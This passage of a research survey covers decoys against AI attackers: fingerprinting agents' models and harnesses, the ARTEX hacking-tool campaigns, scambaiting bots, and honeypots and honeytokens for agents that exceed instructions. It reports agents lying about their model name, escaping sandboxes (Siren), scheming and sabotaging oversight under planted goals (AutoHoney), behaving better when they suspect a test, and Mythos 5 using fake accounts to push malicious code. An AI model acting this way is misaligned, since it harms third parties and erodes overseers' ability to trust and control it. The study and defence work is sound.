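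Zenity Labs gives no counts, so the post can't show how common this is. But the last case is the clearest link between the two kinds of attack. A decoy at the target receives only the commands sent to it, while a decoy in the model's place receives the agent's whole record, so its operator can read the agent's plan and could even warn the intended victim. This works only against attackers who steal access to models, and the decoy has to answer well enough to keep the agent going without helping it attack anyone.

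### Identifying the model and harness

Once an agent has touched a decoy, a defender may want to know what software it is. Two attacks that use the same unusual combination of model and harness may be connected, and an unfamiliar harness may be the first sign of a new tool. *Say Shibboleth* describes traps that require the agent to reveal this information before it can get something it wants.

One trap offers login keys for electrical substations through MCP, a standard that lets AI agents connect to outside tools. It works like this:

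1. To open a session, the agent has to state which model it runs on. The server refuses malformed names and names on a list of common fakes, many of which are retired models.
2. The agent asks for the keys to a site. The server replies with requests for short pieces of writing, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.
3. When the agent has written the last one, it receives fake keys. The defender now has a model name and several paragraphs of text.

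Agents lie quite often here without anyone telling them to, giving at least one false name in 32% of runs. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried 69 names and spellings. Taking the first acceptable name that isn't on the list of fakes identified the right model in 89% of runs, while taking the very first name would have done so in 76%.

The text provides a second clue, because models differ in their wording. The classifier breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, counts them, and gives more weight to fragments that few texts contain. If $f$ is the resulting profile of the attacker's text, $T_m$ the stored profile of model $m$, and $\mu$ the average of the stored texts, the classifier picks

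$$\hat m = \arg\max_m \cos(f-\mu,\ T_m-\mu)$$

This is the known model whose profile differs from the average in the most similar way. To add a newly released model, the defender runs a few test attacks with it and stores the resulting profile.

Writing style alone identified the right model out of 15 45% of the time on the MCP trap and 54% on a second trap, compared with about 7% for guessing. The stated name alone was right 88% and 90% of the time, and using style only when the agent gave no acceptable name raised this to 91% and 92%. So most of the reported accuracy of about 90% comes from agents that answer honestly when asked which model they are.

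To test the method against an operator who expects it, the researchers told six models to give a false name. The models complied in 92% of runs.

| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| Stated name, or style if there is none | 100% | 8% |
| The same, but ignoring names without a stored profile | 100% | 79% |

Identification by writing style was barely affected, but its 77% comes from an easier test than the 45% and 54% above. Only six models attacked, and the classifier already had examples of the single task they performed. The repair in the last row also depends on which false name the operator picks. All three false names in the experiment belonged to models without a stored profile. An operator who told DeepSeek to call itself Grok would defeat the repair, so a defender who suspects this should rely on writing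 style alone.

Harnesses have less influence on what an agent writes, but they differ in how they handle data. Some hide passwords in tool output before the model reads it. A trap can therefore leak three fake credentials and record which one the agent uses and in what form.

| Leaked credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
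| Two-part token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If the agent logs in with the complete two-part token, for example, it isn't running on Hermes Agent with its usual settings. The trap also holds one request open for 150 seconds to measure the harness's timeout, and checks whether requests arrive in parallel or in sequence. Together these clues identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, but about half of the correct identifications relied on weaker evidence that the model's behavior could have produced. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't separate the effects of that harness from those of the model.

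Identifying both the harness and the model matters because attackers combine ones from different companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), someone attacking South Korean banks ran some Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a defender who identified only the harness might have blamed Claude.

*Say Shibboleth* also compares its question about the model with a planted instruction like those in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the question and in none of 30 with the planted instruction. Every agent that read the instruction recognized it as a prompt injection during the attack. Of the 21 that hadn't already seen the word "trap" in the test machine's name, 12 later called the system a honeypot or trap, and one advised its operator to warn other agents. The agents still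 sent 27 messages to the address in the instruction, though most were empty or gave a made-up name. Reworr and Volkov's honeypot needs only a reaction to mark a visitor as a potential agent, so this first step might still work on newer models, but it would reveal the decoy.

*Say Shibboleth* reports that a first small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in a harness called DeepSeek Harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the experiments, so the classifier had no stored profile for them, and the identification must have come from what the agent said about itself. The classifier also can't tell whether a visitor is an AI. It would match a person's writing to the closest model, so the defender needs other evidence that an agent is attacking.

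### Who noticed ARTEX first

ARTEX makes a good test of early warning, because it went from public release to serious crime within three months:

- **July 2026.** A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX as a free tool for authorized security tests, according to the FBI. It can run on many different models, and attackers mostly chose cheap ones from DeepSeek.
- **August.** Criminals and spies were using it by this month at the latest. The FBI gave this date in November, looking back.
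- **September.** Google warned more generally about attackers who build agents to scan targets and steal credentials. CyberInsider describes the evidence as incident investigations, tracking of known attackers and activity that Google's own defenses had detected.
- **1 to 5 October.** Attackers hit seven South Korean financial companies and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, as Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, reported. On 4 October 방 (2026), in *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견*, wrote for ZDNet Korea that ARTEX was a suspect and that four copies of it were running in the country.
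- **8 October.** The security company CrowdStrike publicly tied ARTEX to the bank attacks, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The developer withdrew the tool on the same day, but copies and a commercial version remained available.
- **Late October.** Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reported that the China-linked group Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another espionage campaign. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) put its confirmed deeper intrusions at nine. Google published a detailed report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on 30 October.

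The Korean reports of early October seem to be the first to publicly link ARTEX to an attack. They came after the data had leaked and at least a month after the first misuse. Security companies or governments may have known earlier and kept quiet, so it isn't possible to say who noticed first.

How the attacks were discovered is clearer. Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, explains that investigators in South Korea found traces of ARTEX in the attacks. CrowdStrike then found that the attacker had left folders of ARTEX settings and Claude Code session histories open on the internet. Unit 42 had learned about the attacker it studied through the same kind of mistake. Google's earlier reports also relied heavily on past incidents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, lists its sources as incident investigations,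 the company's Gemini models and its own research.

No one appears to have published a honeypot sighting of ARTEX from before the bank attacks. A honeypot operator may have recorded ARTEX without recognizing it. Elzer and colleagues' decoys, for example, were online for all of August, but one wouldn't expect a fake Ollama server to record an attack on a company's supplier portal.

Scanning the internet for ARTEX itself was more productive. Operators control the software through a web console, which many of them left open to anyone. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) reported on 5 November that the scanning company Censys had found 1,465 exposed copies. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published the same day, counted 1,608 live ones and 2,557 systems that had hosted it at some point. Check Point's researchers could also watch attackers' work from inside their consoles.

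Such a scan can be run before anyone has been attacked. Anyone could have installed ARTEX in July, noted how its console responds and searched for others that respond the same way. The results would have shown how fast the tool was spreading, but distinguishing criminals from legitimate testers would have required a closer look.

### Warning on one network

Inside a network, the evidence for early warning is good. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 attacks by ARTEX on test networks in Amazon's cloud. Every attack touched a canary, most within five minutes. With a sample this small, the true share of attacks that miss every canary could be as high as about 5%. Tracebit also sells canaries and chose where to put them. Still, the result fits the laboratory test by Roh and colleagues, whose router usually recognized ARTEX after five or six requests.

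The FBI reports that some real intrusions went from the first probe to privileged access in under three hours. An alarm in the first few minutes after entry would have left time to react, even if someone took half an hour to read it. It would have been less useful for simpler thefts, which can end much sooner.

The FBI's list of what ARTEX did inside its victims' networks also suggests where decoys would have worked. In one case, ARTEX listed more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and computers. It also requested login tickets for service accounts, which are accounts that programs use, to crack their passwords. A company could add a fake service account to the directory. No program would need a ticket for it, so any request for one would be suspicious. This alarm would detect the ticket request but not the earlier listing of the directory.

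It is unknown whether any of the victims had such decoys. The published accounts don't mention any, but this is only weak evidence that the victims had none, since companies rarely explain how they stopped an attack, and attacks stopped early by an alarm are less likely to become public.

The FBI says ARTEX's traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts from tools other than decoys, but that defenders have little time to respond. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar view from Amazon executives, who say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognizable traces. A decoy adds an alarm reliable enough to cut off an account automatically, as long as legitimate users rarely touch the decoy.

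One of the ARTEX campaigns shows a gap in this protection. The attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and through them gained access to more than 2,250 downstream organizations. A decoy at one of those organizations could raise an alarm only when the attackers reached it, not during the original break-in at another company.

### Warning for the whole internet

Honeypots give useful warning about particular flaws. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* is an example. The developers of Vite, a tool for building websites, fixed a critical flaw on 10 November 2026. An exploit reached HoneyLabs' decoys on 15 November, and three more versions followed within a week. HoneyLabs published the details on 23 November. That was too late for anyone hit in the first eight days, but everyone else could learn from it that the fix was urgent and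 which passwords and keys the attackers wanted. The warning is just as useful whether the attacker is an AI or a script.

Warning of a new AI campaign is harder because agents choose their targets. A worm like Code Red tried random addresses, so a honeypot with enough addresses was almost certain to see it. The agent that Unit 42 observed first looked up 25,209 installations of n8n in a search engine and then probed about 40. If ten of the 25,209 had been honeypots and the agent had picked at random, the chance of its touching at least one would have been

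$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{25{,}209}\right)^{40} \approx 1.6\%$$

It would have taken about 430 honeypots to have a 50% chance of detecting this one attacker. But if a hundred operators had each run the same search independently, ten honeypots would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting at least one of them. A small network of honeypots is therefore likely to miss the first use of a method but detect it once it has become popular. Even a large network may not detect a spy service that targets specific victims.

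Decoys in more locations detect more visitors, because different visitors reach different decoys. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four decoys and 8% contacted all four. A single decoy would have missed a large share of the addresses.

The operator also has to recognize what attacked the honeypot. A web honeypot that ARTEX visited in August would have recorded a burst of familiar attacks that looked much like any scanner's. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* could help identify the attacker's harness and model. An unfamiliar harness that appeared in several countries within a few weeks would be worth investigating, even if nobody knew its name. But if most attackers use the same tool with the same cheap model, as many ARTEX users did, the defender can't use this information to tell which attacks belong together.

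Better lures would probably attract more of these attackers. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for passwords and keys that developers had published by mistake. A defender could plant a fake key there that leads to a decoy service. Ordinary bots also search GitHub for keys, so the service would have to ask for something an ordinary bot can't easily produce, such as a written reason for the request.

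## Scammers, scambaiting bots and automated scam agents

A scam works only if the victim cooperates, so a decoy for scammers has to hold a conversation. Hobbyists known as scambaiters have long done this by hand. A language model can hold thousands of these conversations at once, but scammers can also use one to do their talking, and they lose far less when a decoy wastes a program's time instead of a person's.

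### How much of a scam a model runs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. In romance baiting, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks, then steers them toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust by text, largely from scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

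The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages or their own drafts and copied back a translation, a more polished version or a complete reply. Fewer than 35% described experiments with more automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a fully automated scam, or even a trust-building stage without a human operator.

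Insiders gave cost as the main obstacle, because trafficked labor was cheaper than access to a model. This is hard to reconcile with the low model fees that defenders pay. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system of decoy profiles that talked to 568 scammers in seven weeks and cost about $2 a day in model fees at its peak. Building and supervising the software may be the larger expense. One message CHATTERBOX received ended with "please improve this sentence", presumably meant for the scammer's own language model, which suggests that a person was copying and pasting.

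*Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, including more than $632 million from investment scams. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) gives the FBI's figure for total losses that year as $20.9 billion, so the AI-related share was about 4%. The true share is probably higher, since many victims can't tell whether AI was involved. The AI-related figure also combines cloned voices with AI-written messages, so it doesn't measure how much of the crime was fully automated.

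Automating the trust-building stage looks feasible. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, and 22 finished. They thought both partners were human, but one was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its software split replies into short bursts, added typos, waited up to several minutes before answering and kept the agent offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%.

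Those percentages represent about ten people and four people, so chance could explain some of the gap. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Unlike a stranger on the internet, the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Still, a now-old model kept up a friendship for a week and did at least as well as the humans. Moderation software is unlikely to stop such an agent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly small talk looks harmless.

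In 2024 and 2025, the typical scammer was a person using an AI assistant. Fully automated scams may have become more common since the interviews ended in 2025.

### How a decoy victim works

A decoy victim needs a way to meet scammers and must answer them convincingly, often for days, whereas a spam trap only has to receive messages. A phone company can send a bot the calls it has flagged as fraudulent, or set up decoy numbers and wait for scammers to dial them. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that made first contact by emailing addresses that had already sent scam messages to spam honeypots and similar systems. CHATTERBOX used 37 invented people with profiles on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The profiles liked and reposted popular content but never contacted anyone first.

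A CHATTERBOX conversation goes like this:

1. A stranger writes to one of the profiles. A member of the research team checks that the message looks like a scam and picks a short greeting in reply.
2. A language model continues the conversation from a fixed biography. The software tells it the local time, because early versions cheerfully said good morning in the evening.
3. The scammer often suggests moving to another app. The decoy first asks which apps the scammer uses, then insists on WhatsApp and asks for a number, so the scammer reveals several ways to reach them.
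4. If the scammer wants a selfie, a team member approves one from a set of generated photos that all show the same invented face.
5. When the scammer asks for money, the decoy plays a willing beginner. It asks exactly where to send the payment, then makes an excuse for why that didn't work and asks for another method.

The last step is the most valuable, because it can reveal several accounts. Scammers often collect payments through mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names. Some of these people don't know they are helping a criminal. A bank that learns a mule account's number can watch or close the account before more victims pay into it.

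### What the deployments obtained

The email system in the study by Siadati and colleagues wrote to 2,638 scammers' addresses over five months. It received replies from 48.7% of them, and many of the others were no longer in use. The system obtained account details from 466, or 17.7% of the addresses and roughly a third of those that replied. These rates are approximate because the paper reports 509 successes in one place and 33 in another. Scammers who disclosed an account did so after a median of eight messages and 3.3 days.

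For 120 days, people checked the model's messages before sending them but didn't change them. For another 34 days, they could also edit the messages. The success rate, meaning how often scammers gave up an account, was 17.8% without editing and 17.3% with it, so editing apparently made no difference. Siadati and colleagues report that banks and the authorities received the account details, but don't say how many accounts the banks closed. Siadati also works for Cybera, a company active in this field.

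CHATTERBOX got fewer payment details. Its conversations with at least ten turns averaged 7.8 days and 44 messages. Of these, 2.9% produced a cryptocurrency address and 3.7% a Cash App account, typically only after about 70 messages. The email scammers were probably running quicker frauds, in which the request for money comes early. Romance scammers wait longer to ask for money, so a decoy has to remain convincing for much longer, and a seven-week study will miss some accounts they would eventually have revealed.

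The largest deployment belongs to Apate.ai, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University. Its bots have held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of scammers' time, according to the company's own figures, reported in Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*. That is about three and a half minutes per conversation. Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours, which 300 scam workers would work in about eight weeks at 60 hours a week each. This is a small loss of time for an industry with hundreds of suspected sites.

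Phone calls can be even shorter. 张's *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意，这家“奇葩”公司把骗子整不会了* describes a pilot in which the phone company TPG diverted more than 280,000 calls to Apate and occupied scammers for over 100 days in total. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, but the average was about half a minute. Most callers must have hung up almost immediately, perhaps because they recognized the bot or an automatic dialer had placed the call. TPG has now diverted nearly 590,000 calls, according to EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026).

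The pilot's reported accuracy in detecting scam calls was 98%. If that means 2% of the diverted calls were legitimate, about 5,600 innocent callers reached a bot instead of the person they were calling.

Banks pay Apate for the account numbers, wallet addresses and fake websites that its bots collect. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia confirms that this information reaches its fraud controls almost in real time. *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报* (杨, 2026) reports that another Australian bank used the data to stop 22 scam schemes, and credits Apate's information with a 76% fall in the Commonwealth Bank's reported scam losses. 张 points out that the bank introduced several other protections in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to Apate. The number of accounts that banks closed because of a bot, and the amount of money those accounts had been receiving, would be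 much better evidence than the hours of scammers' time that bots waste.

### What a false lead costs

Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, argues that false alarms are a problem for attackers too, although security researchers usually treat them as the defender's problem. A scammer spends effort on everyone who answers, and most of them never pay. The fewer real victims among the replies, the more selective the scammer has to be. This would explain why some scam emails tell a far-fetched story. The story puts off skeptical people before the scammer spends time on them, and those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

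*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. A simpler explanation may be that beginners send the familiar story because it takes little effort, even if it rarely works.

Newer evidence supports the general point that scammers try to avoid false leads. Romance-baiting workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Some of the scammers who contacted CHATTERBOX used "alaye", a code word by which Nigerian scammers recognize each other, so that they don't waste time on a colleague. (The decoy asked what the word meant.)

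A scammer's profit depends heavily on the cost of each conversation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a successful scam brings in $2,000 and 2% of the real people who reply will pay. The scammer then takes in an average of $40 per real reply, before costs. At $20 per conversation, 50 real replies cost $1,000 and yield one victim, leaving a profit of $1,000. Of the $1,000 cost, $980 is spent on conversations with people who never pay.

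Now add $b$ baits for every real reply. If $v$ is the share of real replies that pay, $Y$ the amount a victim loses and $c$ the cost of a conversation, the scammer's profit per real reply is

$$vY - c(1+b)$$

At $20 per conversation, one bait per real reply reduces the scammer's profit to zero. If an agent lowers the cost to $0.20, it takes 199 baits per real reply. The lower cost is realistic for model fees, since CHATTERBOX's came to less than $0.20 per scammer it talked to, even if every day had cost as much as the most expensive one.

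The defender's return on spending falls just as sharply. If a bait also costs the defender $0.20, it wastes $20 of a human scammer's work, a hundred times its cost, but only $0.20 of an agent's. The defender therefore has to spend about $40 to remove $40 of an agent's profit. Scammers also have less reason to use a far-fetched story when conversations are this cheap, because an agent can afford to keep talking to people who have doubts, and some of them will eventually pay.

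Losing a payment account is a different kind of cost. If each bait obtains an account with probability $a$, and replacing the account costs the scammer $A$, the profit per real reply becomes

$$vY - c - b(c + aA)$$

The table assumes that $a$ is 18%, close to the success rate of the email system, and that a lost account costs $200.

| Cost of one conversation | Baits per real reply that remove the profit by wasting time | The same, if baits also cost the scammer accounts |
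|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $2 | 19 | 1.0 |
| $0.20 | 199 | 1.1 |

Making conversations a hundred times cheaper barely helps a scammer whose main expense is lost accounts. But this result depends heavily on $A$. Creating a new cryptocurrency address costs almost nothing, so a scammer loses little by revealing one unless an exchange blocks the money that passes through it. The formula also assumes that every bait exposes a different account and that the bank closes it. If ten baits report the same account, the scammer loses only one account.

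Wasting time has a human cost as well, since many scam workers are victims of trafficking who face violence if they miss their quotas.

### When both sides are bots

Satyam and colleagues, whose team includes the three researchers behind the email study, call the question of how scambaiting works between two agents "largely unexplored". They study it with a mathematical model. Their scammer starts each conversation with an estimate $p$ of the chance that the other side is a real victim, and revises it after every reply. If baits give that kind of reply $r$ times as often as victims do, the new estimate is

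$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

If a scammer puts the chance that a correspondent is a real victim at 70%, and then gets a reply that baits send twice as often as victims do, the estimate falls to 54%. After enough replies like this, the scammer quits.

With the model's standard settings, scamming becomes unprofitable when baits make up between 55% and 60% of the people a scammer contacts. The number of accounts collected per thousand contacts peaks at about 45% baits, because above that level scammers become so wary that they abandon many conversations before revealing an account. A defender who wants information should therefore use fewer baits than one who wants to make scamming unprofitable. Both percentages depend on invented payoffs, and reaching either one in practice would require an enormous number of baits.

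When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's penalty per message to an eighth of its original value in their simulation, both sides did better. The scammer's average payoff rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points, and the share of baits that obtained an account rose from 21.8% to 32.1% because the scammer no longer left suspicious conversations early. This agrees with the table above, in which accounts still matter when a scammer's time costs little. But the model deducts points from the scammer for time and for giving up on a conversation, not for losing an account. A real operator could instruct an agent to guard its account numbers much more carefully.

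In the model, the defender also wins the arms race if both sides improve at the same pace, but the setup favors that result. In the runs labeled equal-pace, the bait's skill at imitating a victim rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while the scammer's skill at detecting baits rises from 0 to only 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. When only the scammer improved, the share of baits that obtained an account fell from 22.9% to 2.4%.

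In two laboratory studies, both co-authored by Apate founder Dali Kaafar, language models talked to each other. *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) generated 3,200 phone scam conversations and scored how much each side repeated itself. The models playing scammers repeated themselves more than those playing victims, and GPT-4 as the victim scored highest for variety. The score averages the similarity of all the replies in a conversation, so it might not reveal a loop.

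*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 calls in which the same model played both scammer and bait, and each side chose its tactics based on how earlier calls had gone. The calls were capped at 50 turns and averaged 29 with Mixtral, 35 with GPT-4 and 42 with DeepSeek. In the DeepSeek calls, the bait answered with a question in 70% of its turns and the scammer offered reassurance in 64%. Much of each of these calls was probably close to a loop of questions and reassurance, even if the wording kept changing, and a human scammer might have hung up sooner.

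The bait would cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.30 per conversation. It needed three model calls per turn and the scammer needed two, so the defender probably paid slightly more than the attacker. That is a poor exchange if the only goal is to waste the scammer's resources, but it could be worthwhile if the conversation reveals an account that a bank can close.

Neither study tested whether one bot can recognize the other. The scammer in *Game of Phones* could end a call that was going badly, but the setup gave it no way to decide that it was talking to a bait. Real scammers tested whether the decoy was genuine in most CHATTERBOX conversations, and asked for a selfie in 20% of them. An agent could easily run such checks in every conversation. It could also use a list of known signs of baits, which greatly helped the attack agent in *Rouxii*.

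So no one has yet tested the central question of whether a decoy victim can still get payment details from a scam agent that is looking for decoys. A laboratory test would be fairly easy to run. A scam agent would talk to a mixture of decoys and human volunteers playing victims, without knowing which was which, and would lose points for every account it revealed to a decoy and every volunteer it wrongly dropped. The researchers would record how often each side recognized the other, what each side's model cost, and how many accounts the decoys obtained. They should also vary how the scam agent reveals its accounts, because an operator could make it send a small test request first and give the real account number only to people who pay.

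In the field, the first step would be to find out how many scammers are already automated agents. Reply times alone can't show this. In the email study, 12% of scammers' replies arrived within a minute, which could mean an automated system or a person pasting from a script.

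## Decoys for AI agents that exceed their instructions

A company whose own AI agent oversteps its instructions doesn't have to work out whether it is dealing with a person, a script or a model. But the agent is authorized to be there and logs in with an account the company gave it, so the company can't count on the login coming from an unfamiliar place, as a hacker's may.

Companies have widened this access quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Asking a person to approve each step has worked poorly, because users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic instead built an automatic check that catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run.

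Decoys could catch some agents that exceed their instructions, since they react to what an agent does with its access. Before a model's release, researchers test it with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and count how often it takes them. In daily operation, developers place honeytokens where an agent that keeps to its task has no reason to go, and contact with one raises an alarm or stops the agent.

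### Staged opportunities before release

Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes good bait as an opportunity that would help a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) but that a well-behaved model has no reason to pursue. One example is a chance to tamper with the software that monitors the model's reasoning. The researchers use coding tasks from real internal research projects and don't add weaknesses to the code, because the tasks already provide the opportunity.

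*AutoHoney* automates this kind of test. Its software generates opportunities and varies their details, and the researchers placed them in four codebases in real use. They gave the models a conflicting goal through standing instructions, planted documentation or hints in the code. They then varied the conditions to see which led a model to pursue that goal covertly, for instance by sabotaging oversight while supposedly tidying up code.

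Having a conflicting goal strongly predicted misbehavior, as did the intensity of the threat and the breadth of the task, but urgency had little effect. Having such a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even "promote mechanical pencils" produced substantial scheming. But because the researchers supplied the goals, the results can't show how often ordinary models have conflicting ones. A model told to promote pencils may also be following one more instruction, which would be closer to misplaced obedience than to scheming.

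Anthropic's Siren tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent leaves its sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) to finish the task it was given. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

1. The agent receives a routine software task in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes.
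2. A file, password or imitation internet service outside the sandbox would make the task easier.
3. The instructions may add a deadline or ask for a thorough search, but they never tell the agent to leave or give it permission to.
4. A second, hardened sandbox keeps the agent away from real systems.
5. The researchers record whether the agent reached outside, whether it used what it found, and whether any reasonable reading of the task allowed that use.

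Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports on tests of six Claude models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards that ship with released products. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The older Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%.

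Removing instructions that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most 6 points. Similarly, *AutoHoney* found that urgency mattered little and the scope of the task mattered a lot, although the two studies tested different failures.

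Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Much of the original behavior therefore seems to have come from agents interpreting a broad assignment loosely. A company that has never stated the boundary can't easily tell whether an agent that crossed it was disobedient. When Anthropic combined the rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

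Anthropic doesn't treat these figures as estimates of how often agents escape in real use. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the company isn't sure why the newer models do better, though its researchers think that training models to respect limits may have helped. The newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined models' internal activity as well as their words. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but hardly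 estimates how much better or worse it makes the model behave.

A short calculation shows how much a good result could hide. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of the scenarios. It takes the bait at rate $r_T$ when it suspects a test and at rate $r_R$ when it doesn't. The researchers then measure

$$m = s\,r_T + (1-s)\,r_R$$

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so that $r_T = 0$, its rate of misbehavior in situations it takes to be real is $m/(1-s)$. With $s$ at 43%, as in the audit of Mythos 5.2, a measured rate of 1% would correspond to a real rate of about 1.8%. If $s$ were 90%, the real rate would be 10%.

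A clean result has the same problem. No failures in 1,700 independent scenarios would normally mean that the true rate is probably below about 0.2%. If the model suspected a test in 90% of them, only 170 scenarios are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the limit rises to about 1.8%. Both calculations are worst cases, because they assume that suspicion always makes the model behave perfectly.

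That assumption is sometimes false. In *AutoHoney*, recognizing the test usually reduced scheming, but some models took the bait anyway, much as models in the questionnaire study attacked lines they had called traps. Taking the bait despite suspecting a test is therefore more informative than behaving well when suspicious. The result still needs interpreting, because a model may take the bait because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

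A model that has learned to be less careful in tests would be dangerous when a supposed test reaches real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

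Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

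The same doubt applies to Siren, though there is mild evidence that awareness of being tested is not the whole explanation. The newer models mostly stopped short of misusing what they found outside the sandbox, but they still reached outside it fairly often, and a model that wanted to look good in a test could have stayed inside. However, they may have judged that looking around would not count against them.

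Google DeepMind's use of real research code should make a test harder to recognize. A honeytoken in an agent's everyday workplace should be even harder to recognize, because everything around it is real. If an agent leaves all the passwords it finds alone because it suspects some are fake, that spoils a measurement, but an employer still gets the behavior it wants.

### Honeytokens around agents at work

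The personal essay *Honeypots for AI Agents* applies an old idea from network security to agents that run on a user's computer. Such an agent can often read saved passwords, settings and command history, even when its task doesn't require them. A fake credential placed among these files can reveal an agent that searches them without being told to.

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) adds a way to react when an agent merely reads a honeytoken, before it tries to use it:

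1. The defender puts a random string of at least eight characters somewhere off limits, such as a folder outside the sandbox or the name of a server where no agent should run.
2. The agent opens the folder, and the harness adds the string to the record.
3. Before the next request reaches the model, a filter called an inference hook searches the record for the string.
4. If the filter finds it, the request fails, and the model never gets to read the string or choose its next action.

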